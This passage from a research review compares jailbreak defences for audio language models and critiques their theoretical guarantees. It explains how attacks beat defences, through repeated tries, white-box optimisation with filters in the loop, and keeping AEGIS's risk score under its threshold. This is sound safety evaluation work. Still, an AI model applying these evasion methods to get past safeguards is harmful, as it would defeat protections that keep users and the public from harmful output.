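| None | 21.5% | 37.3% | 90.4% | 88.9% | 96.2% | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.4% | 17.0% | 82.1% | 72.9% | 81.0% | 35.7% | 40.2% |
| Azure | 12.6% | 25.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 80.6% | 43.1% | 40.1% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 11.9% | 26.4% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 84.4% | 43.7% | 38.1% |
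| FSD prompt | 9.2% | 24.4% | 74.6% | 80.2% | 78.6% | 40.5% | 38.0% |
| AdaShield prompt | 9.4% | 20.8% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 75.9% | 34.1% | 34.0% |

The published summary lists the results for 600 altered recordings under another attack's name. The table uses the benchmark's detailed results, which clearly show the rates for each attack without a defence.

LlamaGuard 3 stopped nearly every harmful answer to a plain request, but the three persistent attacks still succeeded against it at least 72.9 percent of the time. AdaShield did better against all three. The two defences are nearly level on average, and their order depends on which attacks are counted. LlamaGuard 3 is ahead when the persistent attacks are left out.

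AdaShield also made successful attacks take longer. The search through altered recordings needed an average of 105.5 tries instead of 57.7, and AdvWave needed 6.3 rewrites instead of 4.3. These averages exclude requests on which the attack never succeeded, so they don't capture the full effort that the defence imposes. Even so, two extra rewrites would add little work to an automated attack. The JailbreakBench prompt did even less against AdvWave, which needed slightly fewer rewrites with it than without it.

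### Why the filters look almost free

*JALMBench* recommends filtering answers because both filters left accuracy almost unchanged, while AdaShield lowered it by 6.3 points. But accuracy was measured on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, whose answers contain nothing a content filter should block. The test can show whether a prompt confuses a model, but not how often a filter blocks legitimate answers about drugs, violence or fraud. The study doesn't measure benign refusals at all, so it shows only that filters rarely interfere with the easiest requests.

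AdaShield also reduced accuracy unevenly across models. DiVA fell from 36.0 to 9.7 percent and Qwen2-Audio from 44.2 to 25.3 percent, and together they account for 60 percent of the total loss. SpeechGPT, Spirit LM and SALMONN scored below 10 percent even without a defence, so their scores could not fall much. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so these three models often failed to give a usable choice.

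The picture is different for the three models with the highest accuracy:

| Model | Attack success: no defence | LlamaGuard 3 | AdaShield | Accuracy: no defence | AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 35.2% | 21.2% | 19.7% | 88.6% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.7% | 27.2% | 20.7% | 87.0% | 85.7% |
| VITA-1.5 | 57.5% | 38.0% | 28.2% | 71.2% | 67.0% |

AdaShield stopped more attacks than LlamaGuard 3 on all three models, and it lowered Gemini's accuracy by only 1.3 points. It barely changed attack success on SpeechGPT (40.4 to 39.8 percent), possibly because a prompt can work only if the model understands and follows it. GLM-4-Voice is an exception, because it answered more than half of the questions correctly, but none of the three prompts lowered its attack success by more than about six points. LlamaGuard 3 lowered it by 12.

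These results don't show that AdaShield is a safe choice for newer models, because *SARSteer* found heavy over-refusal with it, which multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure. The commercial models in *JALMBench* are also old (the GPT-4o-Audio version dates from December 2024), so these rates are weak evidence of how the two companies' current models perform.

### Does the way a model represents sound matter?

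Most of the open models in *JALMBench*, such as Qwen2-Audio, pass continuous vectors from an audio encoder to the language model. Three convert speech into discrete units from a fixed list, which the language model handles much like written tokens. *JALMBench* concludes that discrete units, combined with training on mixed speech and text, are the most promising route to safe audio models. Group averages calculated from its results support this only weakly.

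| Audio input | Models | No defence | LlamaGuard 3 | AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete units | 3 | 49.5% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| Continuous vectors | 7 | 57.0% | 37.7% | 34.0% |
| Commercial models | 2 | 48.5% | 24.2% | 20.2% |

Without a defence, the discrete group was somewhat safer, but two of its three models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, could barely handle the spoken questions and may look safer for that reason alone. Results in the continuous group range from 34.7 percent for DiVA to 70.3 percent for LLaMA-Omni, a much larger difference than the one between the groups. With either defence, the discrete group was the least safe of the three groups.

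The study's main evidence is that GLM-4-Voice, which uses discrete units, gave harmful answers to similar shares of written and spoken requests (18.7 and 19.5 percent). Elsewhere, however, the study reports a rate of 26.4 percent for the same spoken requests. Qwen2-Audio's rates were equally close with continuous vectors (6.9 percent for text and 7.3 percent for speech), but LLaMA-Omni's were far apart (9.6 percent for text and 58.9 percent for speech). How developers train the connection between speech and text seems to matter at least as much as the format of the audio.

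### Where the two studies agree

In both studies, every defence lowered average attack success, but none came close to eliminating it. Defensive prompts also noticeably impaired ordinary use, causing refusals in one study and wrong or missing answers in the other. Both studies found that an attack's success depends on the time spent on it. *JALMBench* estimates that about 10 seconds per request is enough for a success rate near 40 percent, while a rate above 60 percent takes at least 100 seconds. Feng and colleagues measured a similar 37.6 percent for role-play and fiction at 11.9 seconds, although the two teams used different hardware.

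Defensive prompts withstood repeated tries much better in the tests by Feng and colleagues than in *JALMBench*. The prompt used by Feng and colleagues cut the signal search's success rate from 22.3 to 2.2 percent, while the best prompt in *JALMBench* cut a similar search's rate only from 88.9 to 60.2 percent. The *JALMBench* search had 600 tries per request, compared with 20 for Feng and colleagues, but the prompts, models and audio changes also differed, so the number of tries may not fully explain the gap.

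The two studies' results can't be pooled because they have no model or defence in common. The studies also used different requests and judges, and even plain requests without a defence led to harmful answers at very different rates, 7.1 percent in one and 21.5 percent in the other. Their averages weight attacks differently too, as a third of the conditions in *JALMBench* are persistent attacks that succeed about nine times in ten on undefended models. The gap between AdaShield's 34.1 percent and VoiceShield's 16.5 percent therefore reflects differences between the tests more than differences between the defences.

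Feng and colleagues didn't test output filters, and *JALMBench* didn't test input guards. Neither study combined a guard with a prompt, although Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the two might complement each other, because the guard worked better against literal jailbreaks and the prompt worked better against everything else. The combination would refuse at least as many harmless requests as the guard alone, and probably more than the prompt alone.

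### Steering and retraining on one model

The comparison in *AEGIS* includes methods that both larger studies left out. Its developers retrained or rebuilt several of them on their own data and tested them on attacks from three benchmarks: AJailBench, *JALMBench* and the dialogues of SACRED-Bench. The last column gives the increase in refusals on a spoken version of XSTest. Undefended Qwen2-Audio refused 36.8 percent of these prompts.

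| Defence | Unsafe answers, AJailBench | Unsafe answers, JALMBench | Unsafe answers, SACRED-Bench | Added refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55% | 16.70% | 42.45% | – |
| RRS (retraining) | 11.61% | 26.32% | 38.71% | 11.3 |
| OmniSteer | 12.21% | 17.02% | 42.96% | 0.8 |
| SARSteer | 4.43% | 6.13% | 26.91% | 41.6 |
| Transcription by Whisper | 12.15% | 31.09% | 3.17% | 1.4 |
| AEGIS | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.00% | 5.3 |

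SARSteer was the only competing published method that greatly reduced unsafe answers on all three benchmarks, but it raised the refusal rate for harmless requests to 78.4 percent. *SARSteer* didn't report how often steered Qwen2-Audio refuses safe questions, so this result is more informative on that point. SARSteer also caused far more refusals of harmless requests than the defensive prompt in the same test, which raised the rate by 12 points.

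RRS did much worse here than in its developers' test, where it raised refusals by at most 1.4 points. It relies on pairs of harmful and harmless questions that differ by only a few words, and the training data here probably lacked pairs that close. The result therefore isn't a fair measure of what RRS can do, though it does suggest that the method depends on its training data.

Transcription had the most uneven results. It almost eliminated unsafe answers on the SACRED-Bench dialogues, probably because the model recognised harmful words more readily in writing than in overlapping or multi-speaker audio. On the JALMBench attacks, it nearly doubled the rate of unsafe answers. Some of those attacks come from research on text models and may have worked better as clean transcripts than as speech.

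AEGIS combines detection with retraining. A small classifier reads one of the model's middle layers, and if it detects risk, it switches on trained corrections in later layers while the original weights stay frozen. Much of AEGIS's advantage comes from applying these corrections selectively. When the classifier was removed and the corrections were applied to every request, added refusals rose from 5.3 to 21.9 points with little change in safety. SARSteer also acts on every request, which may partly explain its high refusal rate.

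AEGIS looks somewhat better in the comparison with rival defences because the model used was Qwen2-Audio. Across all six models its developers tested, unsafe answers averaged 2.6 percent when the training data excluded the benchmark under test, compared with about 0.5 percent on Qwen2-Audio. On Voxtral-Small, 10.3 percent of answers were still unsafe on AJailBench and 13.2 percent on JALMBench, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.2 to 12.8 percent. These results are still good, but they are closer to what an operator should expect on an unfamiliar model than the near-zero rates on Qwen2-Audio.

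## Do the theories behind the defences hold?

Researchers can't test every attack, so some developers also give a theoretical reason why their defence should work on untested ones. ALMGuard, which adds one computed perturbation to every spectrogram to make refusal more likely, has the most formal argument. Its developers, Jin and colleagues, prove a theorem about unseen attacks and a bound on the harm to ordinary requests. However, the theorem's conditions don't hold for the perturbation they computed, and the bound contains two constants that they never measured.

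### ALMGuard's theorem about unseen attacks

The theorem concerns the safety loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to give the target refusal. Let $\widehat{R}(\delta)$ be the average loss with perturbation $\delta$ on $n$ training examples, and $R(\delta)$ the expected loss on real attacks. Suppose that the examples are independent draws from the real attacks, that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that $\delta$ is fixed in advance. Then, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

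$$R(\delta) \le \widehat{R}(\delta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. At 95 percent confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\ln(2/\alpha)$ is 3.69, so the error term is $\sqrt{3.69/100} = 0.19$ for 50 examples and $\sqrt{3.69/300} = 0.11$ for 150.

ALMGuard's 150 training recordings count as only 50 independent draws, because three attacks altered the same 50 requests. The right error term for new requests is therefore 0.19. For new attacks, the sample size is three, and the same formula gives 0.78. Even 0.78 is optimistic, because Jin and colleagues chose the attacks instead of drawing them at random.

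An error of 0.19 is also larger than it looks. To keep the loss between 0 and 1, the proof averages it over the tokens of the refusal and divides by $\ln V$, where $V$ is the model's vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\ln V$ is 11.5, so 0.19 corresponds to an ordinary loss of 2.2 per token. A token with that loss has a probability of about 11 percent. Even with a training loss of zero, the theorem would allow a model that rarely produces the refusal, and it puts no limit on the attack success rate. Jin and colleagues also don't report the training loss needed to compute the bound.

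### Where the theorem's conditions fail

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a choice made before seeing the data, as Alquier (2021) explains in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. ALMGuard's search picks $\delta$ because it has a low loss on the training requests, so its loss on new requests will probably be higher. Choosing among $M$ candidates adds a cost to the bound:

$$R(\delta) \le \widehat{R}(\delta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

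The error term is 0.41 with a million candidates and 50 examples. ALMGuard's search covers far more candidates, because it adjusts 144,000 numbers (48 frequency bands over 3,000 time steps). Even if each number could take only two values, the error term would be about 32, while the loss itself is supposed to stay below 1.

More refined methods can give tighter bounds. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained informative bounds for models with nearly a billion parameters by training them in a highly compressed form. But their dataset had more than 9 billion tokens, compared with ALMGuard's 50 requests.

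A simpler remedy is to compute the perturbation $\delta$ first and then test it on new requests. The original inequality applies because $\delta$ is fixed before the test. The inequality also works directly on the attack success rate, which always lies between 0 and 1. The closest example is ALMGuard's test against the attack by Gupta and colleagues, which its training didn't include. The attack succeeded on 0.5 percent of 420 requests on Qwen2-Audio. The error term for 420 requests is 0.066, so the true rate is at most about 7 percent. This bound is approximate, because some of those requests were probably among the 50 used in training, and it covers only that attack on similar requests, but it is more informative than the published theorem.

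The loss isn't bounded in the way the proof requires, either. Jin and colleagues state that a token's loss can't exceed $\ln V$, but that is the loss when a model gives every token the same probability. The loss can be higher if the model gives another answer a much higher probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a refusal token with a probability of one in ten million has a loss of 16.1, or 1.4 after scaling. Successful jailbreaks could well produce such values, since they make a harmful answer more probable.

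This flaw is fixable. Lotfi and colleagues mix the model's prediction $p$ with a small share $\lambda$ of uniform guessing:

$$\tilde{p} = (1-\lambda)\,p + \frac{\lambda}{V}$$

With smoothing, the loss can't exceed $\ln(V/\lambda)$, which is 16.1 for $\lambda = 0.01$. Dividing by this bound instead of $\ln V$ would fix this part of the proof, but the guarantee would then apply to the smoothed predictions.

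The theorem's most important condition in practice is that future attacks come from the same distribution as the training examples. On Qwen2-Audio, ALMGuard did little against spoken persuasion, which came from a different distribution, or against the three benchmarks in *AEGIS*. These results don't contradict the theorem, but they show how narrow its guarantee is. An adaptive attacker violates the condition on purpose, and adding more training examples wouldn't prevent that.

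Jin and colleagues say in their abstract that theory and experiments demonstrate robustness to seen and unseen attacks. The experiments support this for one unseen signal attack in a static test, but the theorem adds almost no further support.

### The bound on harm to ordinary requests

The second result limits how much ALMGuard can change the loss on a harmless task, such as following a spoken instruction:

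$$|\Delta \mathcal{L}| \le G_{\max}\, L_{\text{enc}}\, k\,T\,\epsilon$$

Here $k$ is the number of perturbed frequency bands, $T$ the number of time steps, and $\epsilon$ the largest change to any entry of the spectrogram. $L_{\text{enc}}$ limits how far the encoder's output can move per unit of change in the spectrogram, and $G_{\max}$ limits how steeply the task loss can change with that output. If both constants are small, the perturbation can't change the task loss much.

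With ALMGuard's usual settings, $kT\epsilon$ is $48 \times 3{,}000 \times 0.5 = 72{,}000$. The bound therefore guarantees that the loss changes by no more than 0.1 only if the product of $L_{\text{enc}}$ and $G_{\max}$ is at most 1.4 millionths. Jin and colleagues measured neither constant. They argue that $L_{\text{enc}}$ should be moderate because the mask avoids bands that matter for speech recognition, and that $G_{\max}$ should be moderate because language models tolerate small changes to their inputs.

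Both arguments are plausible, but they don't establish values anywhere near that small. The mask uses gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes to the original recording, but the perturbation can change an entry by 0.5. The perturbation could also have little effect on transcription and still change the encoder's output, because the recogniser's decoder may be insensitive to a change that matters for another task.

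The measured word error rates are better evidence. On Qwen2-Audio, perturbing 16 selected bands raised the rate by 0.76 points, perturbing 48 raised it by 1.85, and perturbing all 128 raised it by 20. The bound would grow only 2.7 times between 48 and 128 bands if its constants stayed the same, while the measured increase grew almost eleven times. The bound applies to a loss other than word error rate, so the two needn't match, but the jump suggests that the mask leaves out the bands where perturbation harms speech recognition most.

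### Do models have safety shortcuts?

Neither result addresses ALMGuard's central hypothesis, that safety-trained models already contain safety shortcuts. The defence could work without them, because gradient descent can find perturbations that make a model give many chosen answers, including harmful ones. Finding one that produces "I'm sorry" therefore doesn't show that a shortcut already existed. A comparison with a model that never had safety training would help test the hypothesis, but Jin and colleagues don't report one.

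They do report that the highest-ranked bands overlap strongly across four models, and suggest that the models may use similar shortcuts. A simpler possible cause is that the transcription part of each band's score comes from the same recogniser, Whisper, for every model.

In their survey, Luo and colleagues go further and call it a discovery that audio models rely on specific frequency bands for safety judgements. The experiments show only that changing some bands affects the loss on one refusal sentence more than changing others. Jin and colleagues never compared their 48 bands with 48 random ones, so it isn't even certain that the selected bands are better for safety.

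### A frequency audit of one attack

*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, an audit from October 2026, shows that a ranking of frequency bands can easily mislead. The researchers tested AdvWave-P, an attack that adds an optimised perturbation to the whole recording, on Qwen2-Audio with 520 AdvBench requests. They removed one band of the perturbation at a time and left the speech unchanged. Attack success was 0.8 percent on clean recordings and 76.7 percent with the full perturbation.

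| Band removed from the perturbation | Share of its energy | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0–344 Hz | 10.0% | 24% |
| 382–725 Hz | 8.9% | 17% |
| 764–1,117 Hz | 7.2% | 29% |
| 1,162–1,656 Hz | 10.1% | 14% |
| 1,722–2,455 Hz | 10.5% | 11% |
| 2,554–3,640 Hz | 14.6% | 7% |
| 3,786–5,396 Hz | 14.7% | 9% |
| 5,613–8,000 Hz | 24.2% | 5% |

Removing the top band cut attack success to 5.4 percent, but this may not mean that the attack is concentrated there, because the top band also contains the most energy. Ranking the bands by energy alone gives almost the same order as ranking them by the effect of removing them. The two rankings differ only by two swaps between neighbours, and their rank correlation is 0.95, where 1 would mean identical order.

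The perturbation seems to depend on a pattern spread across the spectrum. Removing even the least important frequency band cut attack success to 29 percent, and no single band on its own produced more than 2 percent. An attack that sat in one band should work with that band alone and still work when any other band is removed.

The results also depend on how the spectrum is divided. Removing any one of eight bands of equal width in hertz left attack success at 30 percent or less, while removing any one of eight bands of equal energy left it between 7 and 16 percent. With 16 bands of equal energy, removing the narrow band from 7,520 to 7,960 Hz cut success to 10 percent, the largest drop at that resolution. The researchers had no matched random removal to compare it with, so they treat this result as unresolved.

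### Energy isn't the whole explanation

The researchers also removed the same amount of energy from the same number of frequency bins, but scattered the bins at random. Removing a continuous band did more damage in every case, especially at low frequencies, so the arrangement of the removed bins matters too. Near the top of the spectrum, both kinds of removal stopped nearly all attacks.

When the researchers turned down the whole perturbation to remove as much energy as each band contained, it had little effect, and attack success stayed between 75 and 79 percent. This doesn't prove that location matters, because turning down the whole perturbation changes it much less than removing a band does. If a band holds a share $e$ of the energy, removing it moves the perturbation by $\sqrt{e}$ of its length, while turning everything down moves it by $1-\sqrt{1-e}$. For the top band, these values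 are 0.49 and 0.13.

In a pilot on 20 other requests, the researchers recomputed the attack using only part of the spectrum. It succeeded 95 percent of the time with the full spectrum, 86 percent on average with random selections covering about half of it, and 25 percent with the top band alone. An attacker therefore doesn't seem to need any particular band, and a defence that blocks one band could stop working once the attacker recomputes the perturbation.

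A real filter would also be less precise than these removals, because it would have to act on the speech and the perturbation together. Jin and colleagues tested one such filter, downsampling, which removes everything above 7,000 Hz. With the filter, their version of AdvWave-P still succeeded 34.8 percent of the time on Qwen2-Audio, compared with 80.8 percent without it.

### How far the audit reaches

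The audit removed about 10 percent of the attack's energy from the bands that ALMGuard's mask selects. The attack then succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 15.0 to 18.7 percent for 20 random masks matched for energy and bandwidth. This result is inconclusive, and it doesn't test ALMGuard itself, which uses the mask to choose where to add a defensive perturbation, not to identify which parts of an attack are essential.

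The findings come from one attack at one strength, and mainly from one model. The researchers also tested LLaMA-Omni, but it already complied with 41 percent of the clean harmful recordings, and the attack raised that to only 61 percent, too small an increase to compare bands. On Qwen2-Audio, the same bands were most and least important for a separate set of 70 requests from JailbreakBench, so the broad pattern doesn't depend on AdvBench alone.

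One of the researchers checked the judge by labelling 220 answers without knowing which condition each came from. Among the 120 answers to attacked recordings, the judge missed 13 of 99 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2 of 21 safe answers. Correcting for these errors would raise the full attack's success rate to about 87 percent. The same correction would make the 5.4 percent figure negative, so the judge's error rate must differ between conditions. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain. A second annotator could have shown how much the labels depend on one person's judgement.

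### Does a jailbroken model still recognise harm?

*AEGIS* proposes a different theory, which it calls the risk-to-refusal gap. It argues that a jailbroken model still has information about the risk in its middle layers but fails to turn it into a refusal. The paper tests this by training a linear classifier at each layer to separate harmful requests that had succeeded from harmless ones, and by estimating how strongly each layer favoured words that open a refusal. The classifiers did well from the middle layers onwards, while the preference for refusal words stayed near zero.

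The low tendency to refuse is unsurprising, because the developers had selected requests that the model answered. The classifiers are more informative, but they may detect the attack instead of the harm. In the frequency audit, a classifier on Qwen2-Audio's activations perfectly separated harmful recordings with the perturbation from the same recordings without it. The requests were identical, so the classifier can only have used the sound. A classifier given only the spectrogram also separated them perfectly.

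AEGIS still worked on benchmarks left out of its training, even though the three benchmarks use different kinds of attack, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the harmless speech in its tests was ordinary synthetic speech, so a detector of unusual audio could also have left most of it alone. Testing AEGIS on harmless requests altered in the same ways as the harmful ones would distinguish between the two explanations, but the developers report no such test.

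## What survives an attacker who adapts

A defence that stops existing attacks can still fail when an attacker designs new ones to get around it. It helps to sort attackers into four levels, based on what they know about the defence and how often they can try.

| Rung | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Fixed attack | Prepares the audio without regard to the defence |
| Repeated tries | Sends many variants to the defended system and keeps any that work |
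| Informed attack | Designs the attack around how the defence works, but has no gradients |
| White-box attack | Optimises the audio using the gradients of the model and the defence together |

Djanibekov and colleagues tested SPIRIT, their patching defence, with a gradient-based attack that they had optimised without SPIRIT in place. However sophisticated, this is a fixed attack and belongs on the lowest rung. They nonetheless argue that SPIRIT withstands a highly capable attacker who can compute gradients through the target model, and that tests with weaker attackers are therefore unnecessary.

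Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker even without gradients. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences for text models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). One was MELON, which checks for injected instructions by running the model a second time with a different task and comparing its actions across the two runs. An automated search beat MELON 76 percent of the time when given no information about how it worked, and 95 percent of the time when given full details.

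An attack on a higher rung isn't always stronger. On a selected set of text defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while human participants in a public competition collectively broke all of them. A white-box test with an optimised sound also doesn't measure how well a defence resists spoken persuasion.

### The hardest known test of each defence

The table places each defence on the highest rung with a known result on audio. The last column gives attack success without and with the defence. A dash means the known tests used only fixed attacks or plain harmful requests.

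| Defence | Highest rung | Attack success there |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | White-box attack | 87.9 → 28.8% |
| Plain safety fine-tuning | White-box attack | 87.9 → 51.5% |
| ALMGuard | White-box attack | 78.1 → about 66% |
| Noise, smoothing, downsampling | White-box attack | 78.1 → above 70% |
| Self-Reminder, In-Context Defense | White-box attack | 78.1 → above 70% |
| Defensive prompt from the ten-model comparison | Repeated tries (20) | 45.8 → 9.8% |
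| VoiceShield | Repeated tries (20) | 45.8 → 44.1% |
| AdaShield prompt | Repeated tries (600) | 88.9 → 60.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 on answers | Repeated tries (600) | 88.9 → 72.9% |
| FSD prompt | Repeated tries (600) | 88.9 → 80.2% |
| Azure AI Content Safety on answers | Repeated tries (600) | 88.9 → 81.8% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | Repeated tries (600) | 88.9 → 82.5% |
| OmniGuard, SALMONN-Guard, AudioGuard | Fixed attack | – |
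| Transcription by Whisper | Fixed attack | – |
| SPIRIT and its denoiser | Fixed attack | – |
| SARSteer, OmniSteer, ARGUS | Fixed attack | – |
| SEA, RRS | Fixed attack | – |
| AEGIS | Fixed attack | – |

The order reflects how hard the tests were, not how good the defences are. SARSteer might do better or much worse than ALMGuard under a white-box attack. The percentages aren't comparable across tests either, because the models, attacks and limits on the audio all differ.

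Harder tests may exist for some of the defences in the lower rows. *AEGIS* acknowledges that its evaluation doesn't cover attacks aimed at the defence itself. None of the audio results comes from an attacker who knows about the defence but has no access to gradients, such as a person who has read about it and tries to talk their way past it. This may be the most likely kind of serious attacker for a commercial voice product.

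### ALMGuard under white-box attack

Jin and colleagues tested ALMGuard and five simpler defences on LLaMA-Omni in a white-box setting. The attacker knew everything, including the exact perturbation that ALMGuard adds to each spectrogram, and optimised the AdvWave attack with the defence in place.

In the static test on this model, ALMGuard cut AdvWave's success rate from 78.1 to 2.9 percent. In the adaptive test, the rate was only 11.9 percent below the undefended rate. Jin and colleagues probably mean percentage points, since they describe a drop from 29.3 to 1.9 percent against another attack as a reduction of 27.4 percent. That would put the success rate in the adaptive test at 66.2 percent, or 68.8 percent if they mean a relative reduction.

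On 520 recordings, these rates correspond to 406 successful attacks without a defence, 15 against ALMGuard in the static test and about 344 in the adaptive test. ALMGuard therefore prevented about 391 successes in the static test and about 62 when the attacker took it into account. Jin and colleagues call this strong robustness to adaptive attacks, which is hard to accept when about two in three adaptive attacks succeeded.

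The claim that ALMGuard did best of the six is better supported. The other five all had attack success rates above 70 percent, including In-Context Defense, which had held AdvWave to 21.7 percent in the static test. But if the lowest of those five rates was just above 70 percent, ALMGuard's lead was between one and four points. Each test was run only once, so a lead that small could be due to chance.

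ALMGuard probably collapses because it adds the same numbers to every request. An attacker who knows those numbers can treat the defended model as a slightly different model and use gradients against it as effectively as against the original.

An operator could keep the perturbation secret. ALMGuard's search starts from random values, so two operators protecting the same model would probably end up with different perturbations. An attacker could download the model, compute several perturbations and look for audio that jailbreaks the model despite all of them. It is an open question whether that audio would also work against the operator's secret perturbation. This would be useful to test because it is closer to the situation of someone attacking a real service.

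Jin and colleagues describe defences carried over from text models and older audio systems as largely ineffective against attacks made for audio models.

### Why including a filter can strengthen an attack

Jin and colleagues report that for some traditional audio defences, including smoothing, the adaptive attack, which included the filter in its optimisation, succeeded more often than the original attack did with no defence.

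It is easy to see why the attack would recover. Smoothing weakens high frequencies much more than low ones, so it can remove sounds that an attack optimised without the filter relies on. Suppose the attacker includes the filter. Write $S$ for the smoothing, $x$ for the speech, $d$ for the perturbation and $\mathcal{L}$ for the attacker's loss. By the chain rule, the gradient that guides the attack is

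$$\nabla_d\, \mathcal{L}\big(S(x+d)\big) = S^\top\, \nabla \mathcal{L}\big(S(x+d)\big)$$

The factor $S^\top$ weakens the same frequencies as the filter. In a plain gradient step, the part of the perturbation at 7,000 hertz gets about 20 percent of its usual update, and the filter then passes about 20 percent of that, which leaves 4 percent of the usual effect. At 1,000 hertz, 96 percent of the usual effect remains. The optimisation therefore concentrates the perturbation at frequencies that the filter weakens least.

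This doesn't explain why the attack would be stronger than it was with no filter. Jin and colleagues suggest that the filter acts like data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of the data so that a model doesn't depend on accidental details. A perturbation that relies less on exact sample values may be more robust in general.

That explanation fits random noise better than smoothing. Noise changes at every step, so the attacker has to find audio that works on average across many versions. Smoothing applies the same filter every time, so the attack only has to work for that one. Smoothing may still help by steering the attacker's search away from fragile solutions. With only one run, the result could also be due to chance.

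Noise held up better in the adaptive test by Peri and colleagues, perhaps because their attack had to stay very quiet. How well noise protects a model probably depends on how much the attacker may change the sound, so test results should include that limit.

### What twenty tries add

An attacker without gradients can still send one variant after another. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

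$$1-(1-p)^N$$

In the ten-model comparison by Feng and colleagues, plain harmful recordings succeeded 7.1 percent of the time on average. If $p$ were 0.071 and tries were independent, at least one of twenty would succeed $1-0.929^{20}$, or 77 percent, of the time. But the search through accents, emotions and languages succeeded 45.8 percent of the time.

Part of the gap comes from averaging over models. Qwen3-Omni and Fun-Audio-Chat never complied with a plain recording, while Audio Flamingo 3 complied 22 percent of the time. Applying the formula to each model separately and then averaging gives 51 percent, which is close to the observed rate only by coincidence, as the results for individual models show.

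| Model | Plain recording | Predicted after 20 tries | Acoustic search | Signal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 99% | 55% | 62% |
| Voxtral-Small | 19% | 99% | 66% | 40% |
| MOSS-Audio-8B | 7% | 77% | 59% | 34% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 18% | 32% | 3% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0% | 0% | 44% | 3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 0% | 24% | 1% |
| Average of all ten | 7.1% | 51% | 45.8% | 22.3% |

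For Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral-Small, the formula predicts far too many successes. The reason is that harmful requests aren't equally hard. If request $i$ succeeds with its own probability $p_i$, the expected rate over $n$ requests is

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^N$$

In the extreme case where 7 requests out of 100 always succeed and 93 never do, the success rate is 7 percent after one try and still 7 percent after twenty. Audio Flamingo 3's results fall between that case and the simple formula. The model answered 22 requests on the first try and another 33 of the remaining 78 during the next 19 tries. If those 78 were all equally hard, each try would have worked about 3 percent of the time, far below the 22 percent for the full set on the first try. The model evidently answers some requests in almost any voice and usually refuses others.

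The formula predicts too few successes for Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen3-Omni. The zeros alone are weak evidence of this, because zero successes in 100 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent, which would give up to 46 percent after twenty tries. But the signal search also had twenty tries per request, and it succeeded only 3 percent of the time on Fun-Audio-Chat and 1 percent on Qwen3-Omni. The acoustic search's variants must therefore have been more dangerous than the plain recording, not just more numerous. The acoustic search changed both the language and the voice, and either change could be responsible.

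Feng and colleagues had each model always choose the most likely next token, so sending the same recording twenty times would normally give the same answer every time. This is why it matters how much the variants differ. If a product adds some randomness to its answers, the attacker also gets a new chance with each attempt, even with identical audio.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1 percent of safe answers as harmful, and those errors are independent, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail within twenty tries 18 percent of the time. Feng and colleagues' judge agreed well with people overall, but that agreement doesn't measure how often the judge wrongly reported a success. The smallest rates in the signal column suggest that such errors were rare on those models.

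An operator can limit the number of tries. If each try independently has a 2 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 33 percent chance of succeeding within 20 tries and an 87 percent chance within 100. Blocking an account after repeated refusals could therefore help more against an attacker who keeps retrying than a modest improvement in the model would. It would do little against someone who first perfects the audio on their own copy of an open model.

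### What the text results suggest for guards and steering

Adaptive testing is further along for text models than for audio models. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. Against most of the 12, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The team chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence, so the results show that these defences can fail but can't be used to rank them.

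Four of the 12 defenses were filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. An automated search that received each filter's verdict and confidence score beat three of them more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent of the time. Many of the successful inputs didn't look harmful, so a stricter filter would also have blocked more harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

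Audio guards could be easier to beat than text guards, because gradient methods work well on waveforms, whereas Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable on text. But an attack on a guarded audio model has to get past the guard and still get a harmful answer from the model. AudioGuard makes this harder by also checking a transcript from a separate recogniser. The attacker then has to corrupt that transcript while keeping the request clear to the audio model. Measuring how much this helps would require an adaptive test.

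AEGIS, which did so well in fixed tests, has a similar weak point in the classifier that switches on its corrections. When the classifier's risk score $g$, between 0 and 1, is above a threshold, AEGIS changes the activations $h$ in later layers:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g\, B(A(h))$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices, and AEGIS raises the strength $\alpha$ until the output meets a criterion for refusal. AEGIS changes nothing when the score is below the threshold, so an attacker only has to keep that one score low while still getting a harmful answer. Applying the correction to every request would remove this weakness, but AEGIS would then refuse many more harmless requests.

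SARSteer adds the same vector to every request, so it has no such switch. That makes it more like ALMGuard, and an attacker with the model's weights could optimise audio with the vector in place. SARSteer might resist this attack better because it acts at every layer and on every generated token, but we can't tell from the published tests, which use fixed attacks.

### Why the training procedure matters

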